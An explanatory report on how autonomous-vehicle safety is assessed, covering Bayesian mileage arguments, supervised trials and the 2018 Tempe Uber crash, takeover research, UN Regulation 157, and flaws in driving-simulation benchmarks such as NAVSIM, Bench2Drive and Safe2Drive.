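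The starting point is difficult because nobody can justify a probability for every possible death rate. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, but with few or no deaths in the data, the shape of that curve can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, perhaps a single probability, and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to autonomous vehicles from work on systems such as nuclear reactor protection.

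In their example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets that goal. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

1. The other 10% of the probability could lie on any worse rate. The most pessimistic choice is a rate just above the human one. A far deadlier car would soon give itself away, while one that is only slightly too dangerous can easily survive a long test.
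2. The odds in favour of the car start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. A car that meets the goal, with death rate *g*, has a clean record with probability e^(−*gn*). For a car just above the human rate *r*, the probability is e^(−*rn*). A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by e^((*r* − *g*)*n*).
4. With *r* = 1.09 and *g* = 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles, this reaches 2.1 after about 69 million miles.

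That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, because the assessor in the example already had most of the final confidence before any road testing. But if the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50% it is about 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and at 95% the car needs no road test.

The method therefore depends on how the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, proved free of dangerous faults. They also point to simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional methods, although a monitor that misses the same obstacles as the controller would justify much less confidence. There is hardly any such history for general-purpose language models driving cars, so 90% confidence that one is 100 times safer than human drivers would be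 unjustified.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. Zero-failure reasoning, extended to allow for one death, requires 435 million miles instead of 275 million. In the conservative Bayesian example, the requirement rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The prior belief allows a car that meets the goal to be almost perfect, and such a car would practically never kill anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. This result is perhaps too harsh, but it shows that the lower mileage requirement in the Bayesian example depends on a record without deaths.

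Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles a new software version needs after the old version has completed its 69 million. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old, it needs none. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but can trust the new one only for its resemblance to the old. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the doubt is about the roads.

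### Deploying in stages

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method, and recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that widespread use would let the cars learn faster and become safer sooner. That argument is strong if the cars are already somewhat safer than people, but it supports at most a cautious start if nobody knows whether they are.

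In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how cautious the start should be. They ask how likely the fleet is to complete a limited amount of further driving without a mishap, such as a fatal crash, rather than what its death rate is. An operator can run a few cars, use their clean record to justify a bit more driving, and repeat. The table shows how much further driving a clean record supports with 95% confidence of no mishap.

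| Initial confidence that the system's design will never cause a mishap | Further driving supported, as a multiple of driving so far |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

With 92% initial confidence, two clean months with a fixed fleet support another ten months of driving. A growing fleet uses up the supported amount of driving faster. If the number of cars rises steadily from zero, one clean year supports only about another year and a half. If the company doubles production after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

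These multiples suit simple vehicles in protected places, such as a lorry in a mine, where somebody might believe the design has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence in a car for public roads. For an early test fleet, they start with only 80% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents is close to the human average or better, and accept a 10% chance of a mishap. One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. With a clean record, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

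At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, those 4.3 months amount to about 390,000 kilometres. Average human drivers would have roughly a 0.3% chance of causing a death over that distance, compared with the 10% that the operator accepts as an upper limit. The real risk may be far below 10%, but 130,000 clean kilometres can't show that it is. Concluding that testing can continue is much weaker than concluding that the cars are about as safe as human drivers. The calculation also assumes that the software does not get worse and that the cars stay in similar conditions, but a company is likely to change both the software and the conditions as it expands.

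In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman rejects the approach because it exposes other road users to undue risk. The objection also applies to phased releases of software updates. A small first stage limits how many people an unsafe car can hurt, but it does not protect a pedestrian who steps in front of one. That pedestrian has not agreed to take part in the test and is relying almost entirely on the evidence that existed before it began.

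Koopman would expand operation only as the safety case develops, with evidence about the engineering as well as the miles driven. Bishop and colleagues are closer to this position than the dispute suggests. In their table, an operator with 50% initial confidence can drive only another fifth of the distance the fleet has already driven, so rapid expansion depends on having good evidence before the first car goes on the road.

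## Safety drivers and takeover: what a supervised trial measures

Self-driving cars nearly always have a safety driver on board for their first miles in traffic. The driver gives some protection to pedestrians, who never agreed to take part in the test, but also changes what the trial measures. A crash in a supervised trial usually requires both the car and the driver to fail, so a clean record reflects the performance of both. That record can support the claim that the car is safe on its own only if it would have been the same without the driver.

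### One crash rate for two drivers

Suppose that the car makes *h* dangerous errors per mile, meaning errors that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. (This *h* is a rate of errors, not the average harm in the earlier formula.) If the supervisor catches a share *c* of them, the trial records

crashes per mile = *h* × (1 − *c*)

If a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99.9% of them, it would crash once every 10 million miles. American drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles, so the supervised car looks 19 times safer. Without the supervisor, it would crash about 53 times as often as they do.

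Very different cars can produce the same record:

| Dangerous errors by the car | Share the supervisor catches | Crashes in the trial | Crashes with no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 99.99% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 1 per 1 million miles | 90% | 1 per 10 million miles | 1 per 1 million miles |

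Driving further or using a bigger fleet doesn't help to tell these cars apart, because the extra miles only make the estimate of the product more precise. Kalra and Paddock described a different problem, a shortage of miles.

Since April 2026, California has required 50,000 miles with a test driver before an ordinary car can get a permit for driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The car in the worked example would make about five dangerous errors over that distance. It would have a 99.5% chance of finishing without a crash with a test driver, but under 1% without one.

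The catch rate also depends on how much time the supervisor has. An alert person might need a second to notice a problem and press the brake. In that second, a car travels 3.5 metres at DrivingBench's top speed of 3.5 metres per second, and 31 metres at 70 miles an hour. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared then stops the slow car in just under a metre and the fast one in 70. The supervisor therefore needs about 4 metres of warning in the car park and about 100 on a motorway. The DrivingBench operator had an easier job, so a high catch rate there is very weak evidence of the catch rate in fast traffic.

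### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

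The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one operator in the driver's seat. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at about 44 miles an hour on a dry, street-lit road.

| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
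| 5.2 s | Changes the label to "other" and predicts no movement | Still looking down |
| 4.2–2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", predicting either no movement or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Changes the label to "bicycle", at first predicting no movement | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Changes back to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
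| 1.2 s | Predicts a bicycle directly in the car's path; too late to steer around it; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

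The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car only slowed gently, although braking hard would have softened the impact. At the speed it was going, the car covered about 19 metres during the delay.

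Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the Uber software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

This left emergency braking to the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and the longest such glance lasted 26.5 seconds.

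The supervisor's longest glance away from the road came on the previous lap, on the same stretch. Nobody was crossing at the time, so there was no crash. In a crash log, that lap would look the same as one with a vigilant supervisor. A trial reveals a supervisor's lapses only when they coincide with an error by the car, so a company can have a poor catch rate for months without finding out.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after somebody had reported a possible infraction. Even so, in under a year they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. The second person's main task had been to record events on a laptop, but the NTSB points out that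 a colleague in the next seat also keeps watch and reminds the operator to do the job.

Uber had trained its operators on a closed course, using motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians stepping into the road away from a crossing. The company knew about this hazard, but its software could not represent it. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during automated driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so presumably many of these encounters ended well because a person intervened or the pedestrian kept out of the way, but the trips did not make the software any better at handling them.

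The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator, later charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

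That outcome is defensible as a judgement on someone who was watching television at work. But it leaves much of the risk in testing unaddressed, because the next operator will do the same job with the same limits on attention.

### Why vigilance falls as the car improves

People monitor an automated system less carefully than they should because it rarely goes wrong, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. The most important finding for testing is that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so safety drivers tend to become worse supervisors as the car improves.

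At an average of 25 miles an hour, the supervisor of a car that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 miles will wait about 400 hours for it, or ten full working weeks. If the car makes one in a million miles, the wait is about 20 years of full-time work. The supervisor must be ready to act within a second or two throughout, but with each uneventful hour they come to expect that they won't have to.

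The crash rate of a supervised fleet can rise even when its software improves. As an illustration, suppose a car errs once in 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99.9% of the errors, so the trial records one crash per 10 million miles. If engineers reduce the car's errors to one in 100,000 miles but the supervisor's catch rate slips to 99%, the crash rate stays the same. If the catch rate slips to 98%, the crash rate doubles.

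Training helps less than one might hope. The Tempe operator had completed a three-week course and driven that route in automated mode 73 times, and this familiarity may well have made a lapse in attention more likely. Measures that keep the supervisor busy or monitored are more promising, such as two people per car, shorter shifts, and cameras whose footage someone reviews. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited speeds to 25 miles an hour. These changes reduce the harm from a lapse, but they also make the crash record depend even more on factors other than the learned controller.

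### What disengagement reports counted

An obvious way to estimate *h* is to add the dangerous errors that supervisors caught to the crashes, then divide by the miles driven. For years, California's reports seemed to provide roughly this figure. From 2014, the state required companies with testing permits to report each year on their disengagements, when automated driving was switched off because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists and investors divided miles by disengagements and ranked companies by the result.

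Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, and called this a sharp decline. Nuro's system may have become worse, but the company could also have moved to harder streets, tried out new software, or told its drivers to take over sooner. Any of these would have lowered the figure without making the finished product more dangerous.

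In most takeovers, the vehicle would not have crashed even if the safety driver had not intervened. Safety drivers should intervene whenever they have doubts, without waiting to see whether the doubts are justified. For example, an Ohio van that was late to slow for a small object might still have stopped by itself.

A car can log more miles per disengagement than a safer rival if its safety drivers wait longer to take over. In a hypothetical comparison, Company A's car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its safety drivers take over at the first sign of trouble, about once every 500 miles. Company B's car makes one dangerous error every 2,000 miles, and its drivers take over only when a crash is imminent. Company B reports about 2,000 miles per disengagement, four times as many as Company A, although its car makes dangerous errors five times as often. Publishing a ranking based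 on this measure makes the problem worse, because a company can move up by telling its safety drivers to delay taking over.

The reports also left out much of the driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the figures for the year to November 2025, notes that companies did not have to report driving on private roads or in other states, simulation, or commercial operation under deployment permits. A company could therefore do its difficult early testing in Nevada and bring its software to San Francisco only once it worked well. The department warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

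California's DMV has now abolished disengagement reports. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they gave no "meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine interventions. Under the rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies testing with a driver must instead report crashes, miles travelled, hard braking and "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". Such a failure occurs when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. Monthly reporting began only on 26 August, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), so the new figures cover only a short period.

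The new measure should remove a lot of noise, but it may also exclude some informative takeovers. A learned controller can drive towards a pedestrian while every component is working. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. If an alert operator had braked for Herzberg, the company might not have had to report a system failure under the new definition, even though a regulator ought to hear about such an event. California was right to stop publishing a misleading number, but it has not found a way to count the errors that supervisors catch. That would require somebody to judge, for each takeover, what the car would have done next.

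### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service has used several kinds of supervision at once, so its mileage totals need careful reading. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. That autumn, every car there still carried a "safety monitor" with access to a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors into thinking it has San Francisco Robotaxis*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no licence for an autonomous taxi service, it used human drivers.

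On its results call for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported more than 250,000 miles in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and more than a million in the Bay Area with a driver, according to VectorShift's summary. In Austin, a monitor sat elsewhere in the car and could stop it, so those miles measure the car and its monitor together rather than the car alone.

A monitor with a kill switch is probably a weaker supervisor than a driver with a wheel and pedals, because stopping is a good response to a pedestrian ahead but a poor one to a lorry approaching from behind. The Austin miles therefore seem to be somewhat better evidence about the software than the Bay Area miles, since the human could do less to correct its mistakes. To estimate how the cars would have done alone, an outsider would still need to know how often the monitors intervened and what each intervention prevented.

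Tesla began to withdraw the monitors in 2026. It launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April (Tesla, *TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, 2026). By 20 August, the Austin fleet also appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). On 3 September, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

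Some of Tesla's robotaxis are still supervised, however. In November, about two dozen Cybercabs were on public roads around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. That is a sensible way to start in a new city, but a single mileage total for "Tesla's robotaxis" would combine supervised and unsupervised miles, which measure quite different things.

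The unsupervised miles avoid this problem, but there were few of them by the summer. In July, Tesla cited more than 380,000 with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Human drivers would average about 0.7 reported crashes over that distance, with an almost even chance of none. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

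Humans may also be involved when the car is empty. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings to NHTSA is classified as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous blogger critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in a later batch of federal reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, and argues that they cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4. A service can use remote help and still qualify as Level 4, since an operator who only advises a stationary car is not driving it. But if remote operators regularly steer the car out of trouble, the formula should include them, as it does a safety driver.

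The formula then needs another term for crashes that the supervisor causes. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's operators hit a parked car after taking over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. A supervised record can therefore make the software look worse than it is, although it will usually make it look better.

### Handing control to an ordinary driver

Safety drivers are present only during testing, but a Level 3 car in ordinary use still needs a human to take over when alerted. A trial of such a car can therefore include human takeovers without being misleading, but the people taking over must be ordinary owners who have been reading or watching a film, not professionals with a foot over the brake.

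Researchers have mostly studied these takeovers in driving simulators. The car drives itself while the participant does something else, then an alarm sounds and the experimenters time the response. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and responded faster in urgent situations.

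Average takeover times can make takeover look easier than it is. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour, sometimes watching the road and sometimes reading a magazine. The car asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they were watching the road and about 6 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds, so a designer has to plan for the slowest people as well as the typical ones.

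These times record when a person takes the controls, which can be before they understand the traffic. Grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, but working out which cars are nearby and how fast they are going takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long this takes in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own car. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

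Steering is also slow to recover. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered by the driver looking away from the road. They found that drivers could need around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A test that measures only the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel would count such a driver as back in control after perhaps three seconds, even though their steering would remain unsteady for more than half a minute.

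Simulator studies may overestimate or underestimate how long drivers take to respond on a road. Participants may respond less urgently because nobody can get hurt. But they also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving and probably expect an alarm within the hour. An owner whose car has driven itself to work for six months without incident has much less reason to expect one, and the evidence on complacency suggests that this owner would respond more slowly.

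### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the main international regulation for such cars, addresses the possibility that nobody responds. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130.

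The regulation calls the car's request for the human to drive a transition demand. It works roughly as follows.

1. The car monitors whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If the driver seems to be unavailable, it gives a warning, and if that has no effect within 15 seconds it issues a transition demand.
2. It also issues one when it is about to reach the end of its operational design domain (ODD), such as a motorway exit, or when something fails.
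3. It keeps driving while it waits. Within 4 seconds it must make the demand more insistent.
4. If the driver has not taken over after at least 10 seconds, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The stop brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it can't continue the trip safely. After a severe failure, the car can start the manoeuvre without the 10-second wait.

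At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and then needs about another 160 to stop. It must handle everything that happens over that distance. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve rather than hand the emergency to the driver. Uber's design in Tempe instead withheld emergency action and relied on the human driver to intervene when there was the least time to do so.

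The regulation also sets a condition on attention. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. This is better than timing only when the driver's hands reach the wheel, but a camera can confirm only where the driver is looking. A driver who has looked at the road for two seconds would pass the check, while Lu and colleagues' participants needed several times as long to locate the other cars.

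Most takeovers in the experiments took less than ten seconds, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest participant would have missed that deadline by a wide margin. The fallback stop is therefore essential, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash even when it stops as designed. Tests of a Level 3 car should include handovers to unprepared drivers and cases where the driver does nothing.

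### Protection during testing

Safety drivers still make trials much safer. In the worked example, a fleet that drives 10 million miles makes 1,000 dangerous errors, which lead to one crash with safety drivers and 1,000 without them. While there is serious doubt about the software, it would be reckless to drive the first miles in traffic without a supervisor.

Engineers can also study the 999 caught errors and fix their causes. This is probably the best use of a supervised trial, as it was of the Ohio test track.

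A company can protect a supervised trial much better than Uber did. Two attentive people, independent emergency braking, low speeds and regular checks on the operators' attention would each reduce the remaining risk. The NTSB treats these measures as layers because any one of them may fail. But each layer that works prevents a crash that would have counted against the software, so the safer the supervised trial, the less we can learn from its crash record about how the car would drive alone.

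A developer who wants both safety and evidence has to examine takeovers instead of crashes and determine whether the car would have hit something each time if the supervisor had not intervened. Because the event can't be repeated on the road, the developer has to rely on a simulator to calculate, from the recorded positions and speeds, what the car and everyone around it would have done without the intervention.

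## What simulation adds and where it misleads

Besides working out how a drive would have ended without a takeover, a developer can use a simulator to create situations from scratch. The developer can safely test what a car travelling at 40 miles an hour does when a simulated child runs out in front of it, and can repeat the test ten thousand times, in rain or low sun.

Simulation also makes far more runs possible. On a track, testing the 3,456 variations on a pedestrian behind a parked van three times each would take 216 working days. If each run lasts 30 seconds and the simulator works in real time, one computer could do the same runs in about 86 hours, and a hundred computers could do them in less than one. The developer can therefore repeat the whole set after every software update, in case retraining has made the software fail tests it used to pass. Even RAND's 275 million miles become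 feasible, since 10,000 simulated cars averaging 25 miles an hour would cover them in about 46 days.

But a clean record over those miles would put an upper limit only on the death rate inside the simulator. Whether that limit also holds on the road depends on how closely the simulated sensors, vehicles and people resemble real ones, and some popular tests were built with little effort to reproduce them.

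### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the controller receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, which the tester compares with the path the human driver took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths at matching moments. Because the data is recorded, the controller's actions don't affect what it receives next. Such tests are quick and use real images, but they can give a good score to the wrong plan.

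KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example that compares two driving plans with a human driver recorded at 100 kilometres an hour. The first plan stays in the lane but drives at 70, so it falls 8.3 metres further behind the human every second and has an average error of 18.75 metres. The second keeps up the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, and has an average error of only 0.90 metres. By this measure, the dangerous plan is about 20 times better than the safe one.

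A controller can score well without camera images. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, involve little more than driving straight. A network that received only the car's own motion matched the best displacement errors on that dataset.

In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions move the simulated car, and the next images depend on where the car has gone, so small errors can build up as they do on a road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven models. UniAD had the smallest open-loop displacement error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst closed-loop score. The model with the best closed-loop score had an error of 0.92 metres. The relationship between displacement error and closed-loop score was too weak to distinguish from chance.

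### What NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and AlpaSim measure

NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. The controller receives real camera images and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It plans the next four seconds once and can't revise the plan. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan in an overhead view of the scene, while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. The score combines five results, each between 0 and 1:

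score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The whole score is zero if the car leaves the road or has an at-fault collision with another road user. In KE:SAI's example, which uses a simplified version of this score, the slower plan scores 0.70 and the swerve scores 0.

The recorded human drivers score about 95 out of 100 on NAVSIM's test scenes, and a model in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached 94.6, but this does not show that the model is as safe as a human driver. SparseDriveV2, another leading model, averaged 98.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so it hit something in at least 1.5% of its four-second scenes. This isn't a real-world crash rate, because the researchers selected difficult scenes and the other road users couldn't get out of the way. But a scale this coarse cannot distinguish a driver who crashes once in 500,000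 miles from one who crashes once in 5,000.

The second version of NAVSIM also tests recovery from small errors. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered extra views in advance from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path. The controller plans again from each position, and results from positions closer to the end of its first plan get more weight. For 83 planners, this raised the correlation with fully closed-loop simulation from 0.83 to 0.89.

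*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is closed-loop throughout and runs in CARLA, so the controller receives computer-drawn images, along with simulated lidar and radar if it uses them. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing one of 44 scenarios, such as a parked car pulling out. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

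A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route perfectly and stops. A separate success rate counts only routes completed without an offence. The 220 routes total about 33 kilometres, which is enough to compare models on chosen situations but not to estimate how often they would crash.

The software around a model can also do some of its driving. Bench2Drive's default software converts the model's planned path into steering, but it sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) disabled this override on a subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. With the default software, a dummy controller that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant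 speed scored 48.57. Nobody could have told from UniAD's original score how much it depended on the override.

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, combines realistic images with closed-loop driving. It reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes. At each step, a neural network renders what the cameras would see from the car's current position, the controller responds, and the simulator moves the car. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that a separate model of the ground and map detects collisions and departures from the road, so this part of the scoring does not depend on the rendered images.

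KE:SAI helped organise a 2026 competition in which controllers drove thousands of unseen AlpaSim scenes from ten countries. Controllers lost marks for collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. They were meant to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, far faster than any language model in DrivingBench could.

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists several scoring faults that the organisers found. They had not switched on the off-road check for one of the two datasets. In some scenes, a car that followed the human driver's actual path still committed violations. In October, the organisers corrected another fault that had wrongly failed cars, and rescored the existing entries. Companies' private simulators presumably have similar faults, but outsiders can't see a list of them.

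### Safe2Drive

A model can score well on Bench2Drive and still handle fairly common hazards badly. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong models, without retraining, on 100 new scenarios written for the Bench2Drive software. One, LEAD, uses cameras, lidar and radar. The other, SimLingo, which drove into a group of pedestrians in Fail2Drive, uses only cameras and includes a small language model.

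Seventy-five of the scenarios contain roadworks, with lane changes, merges and detours. Ten have pedestrians who jaywalk or stand at a junction. The other 15 hide someone from view, such as a child behind a stopped bus or a worker behind a construction vehicle. The simulated towns were part of the training set, so unfamiliar streets do not explain the results.

LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 on the new scenarios, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. The share of routes completed without an offence fell from 82% to 37% for LEAD and from 67% to 48% for SimLingo. LEAD's advantage over SimLingo, nearly ten points on Bench2Drive, disappeared on the new scenarios.

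| Scenarios | Routes | LEAD's driving score | LEAD's routes with a collision | SimLingo's driving score | SimLingo's routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD could see the child for 1.2 seconds before the collision, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at about 21 kilometres an hour. SimLingo could see the child for only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at about 36. If SimLingo was already driving at that speed, it was about 6.5 metres away when the child appeared. Even instant, firm braking on a dry road would only have cut the impact speed to about 11 kilometres an hour. Part of SimLingo's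 mistake was approaching too fast for what it could see.

SimLingo hit fixed objects on 48% of its stormy-night routes, compared with 18% of its clear-day routes, while LEAD showed no such increase. Sahu and colleagues attribute this difference to LEAD's lidar and radar. Their explanation is plausible, but each route seems to have been run in only one kind of weather, so some of the difference may come from the routes. Poor visibility can't explain most of the red-light violations, because seven of the nine routes with this offence were in clear daylight.

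Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, the SafeDriving Score, which keeps Bench2Drive's penalties and adds others. A collision that the car did not slow down for multiplies the route's score by a further 0.8, and hitting a cone or barrel multiplies it by 0.5. Each stretch where the car strays too far from its lane multiplies it by 0.95 or 0.9, depending on the distance. A car that completes a route but hits a pedestrian without slowing would therefore get 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. The average over all routes is then multiplied by a comfort score, the share of short segments in which the car's movements stayed smooth. LEAD's result is 36.88 × 0.321, or 11.85, and SimLingo's is 15.27.

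Most of the drop from about 40 to these figures comes from the comfort score, which may not measure comfort very well. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues studied Bench2Drive's comfort score, which uses the same six measures of motion as Safe2Drive's and also divides the drive into segments of equal time. Across eight models, it mostly reflected how long the car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97. Safe2Drive's score probably shares some of this bias, so the collision rates are better evidence.

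Sahu and colleagues do not report how a human or a hand-written program would do on the same routes, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. There are only ten jaywalking routes, and LEAD's seven collisions on them are compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often drivers meet them, so although the results show convincingly that two models with excellent scores still fail at roadworks, they do not show how many crashes per mile this would cause.

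### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

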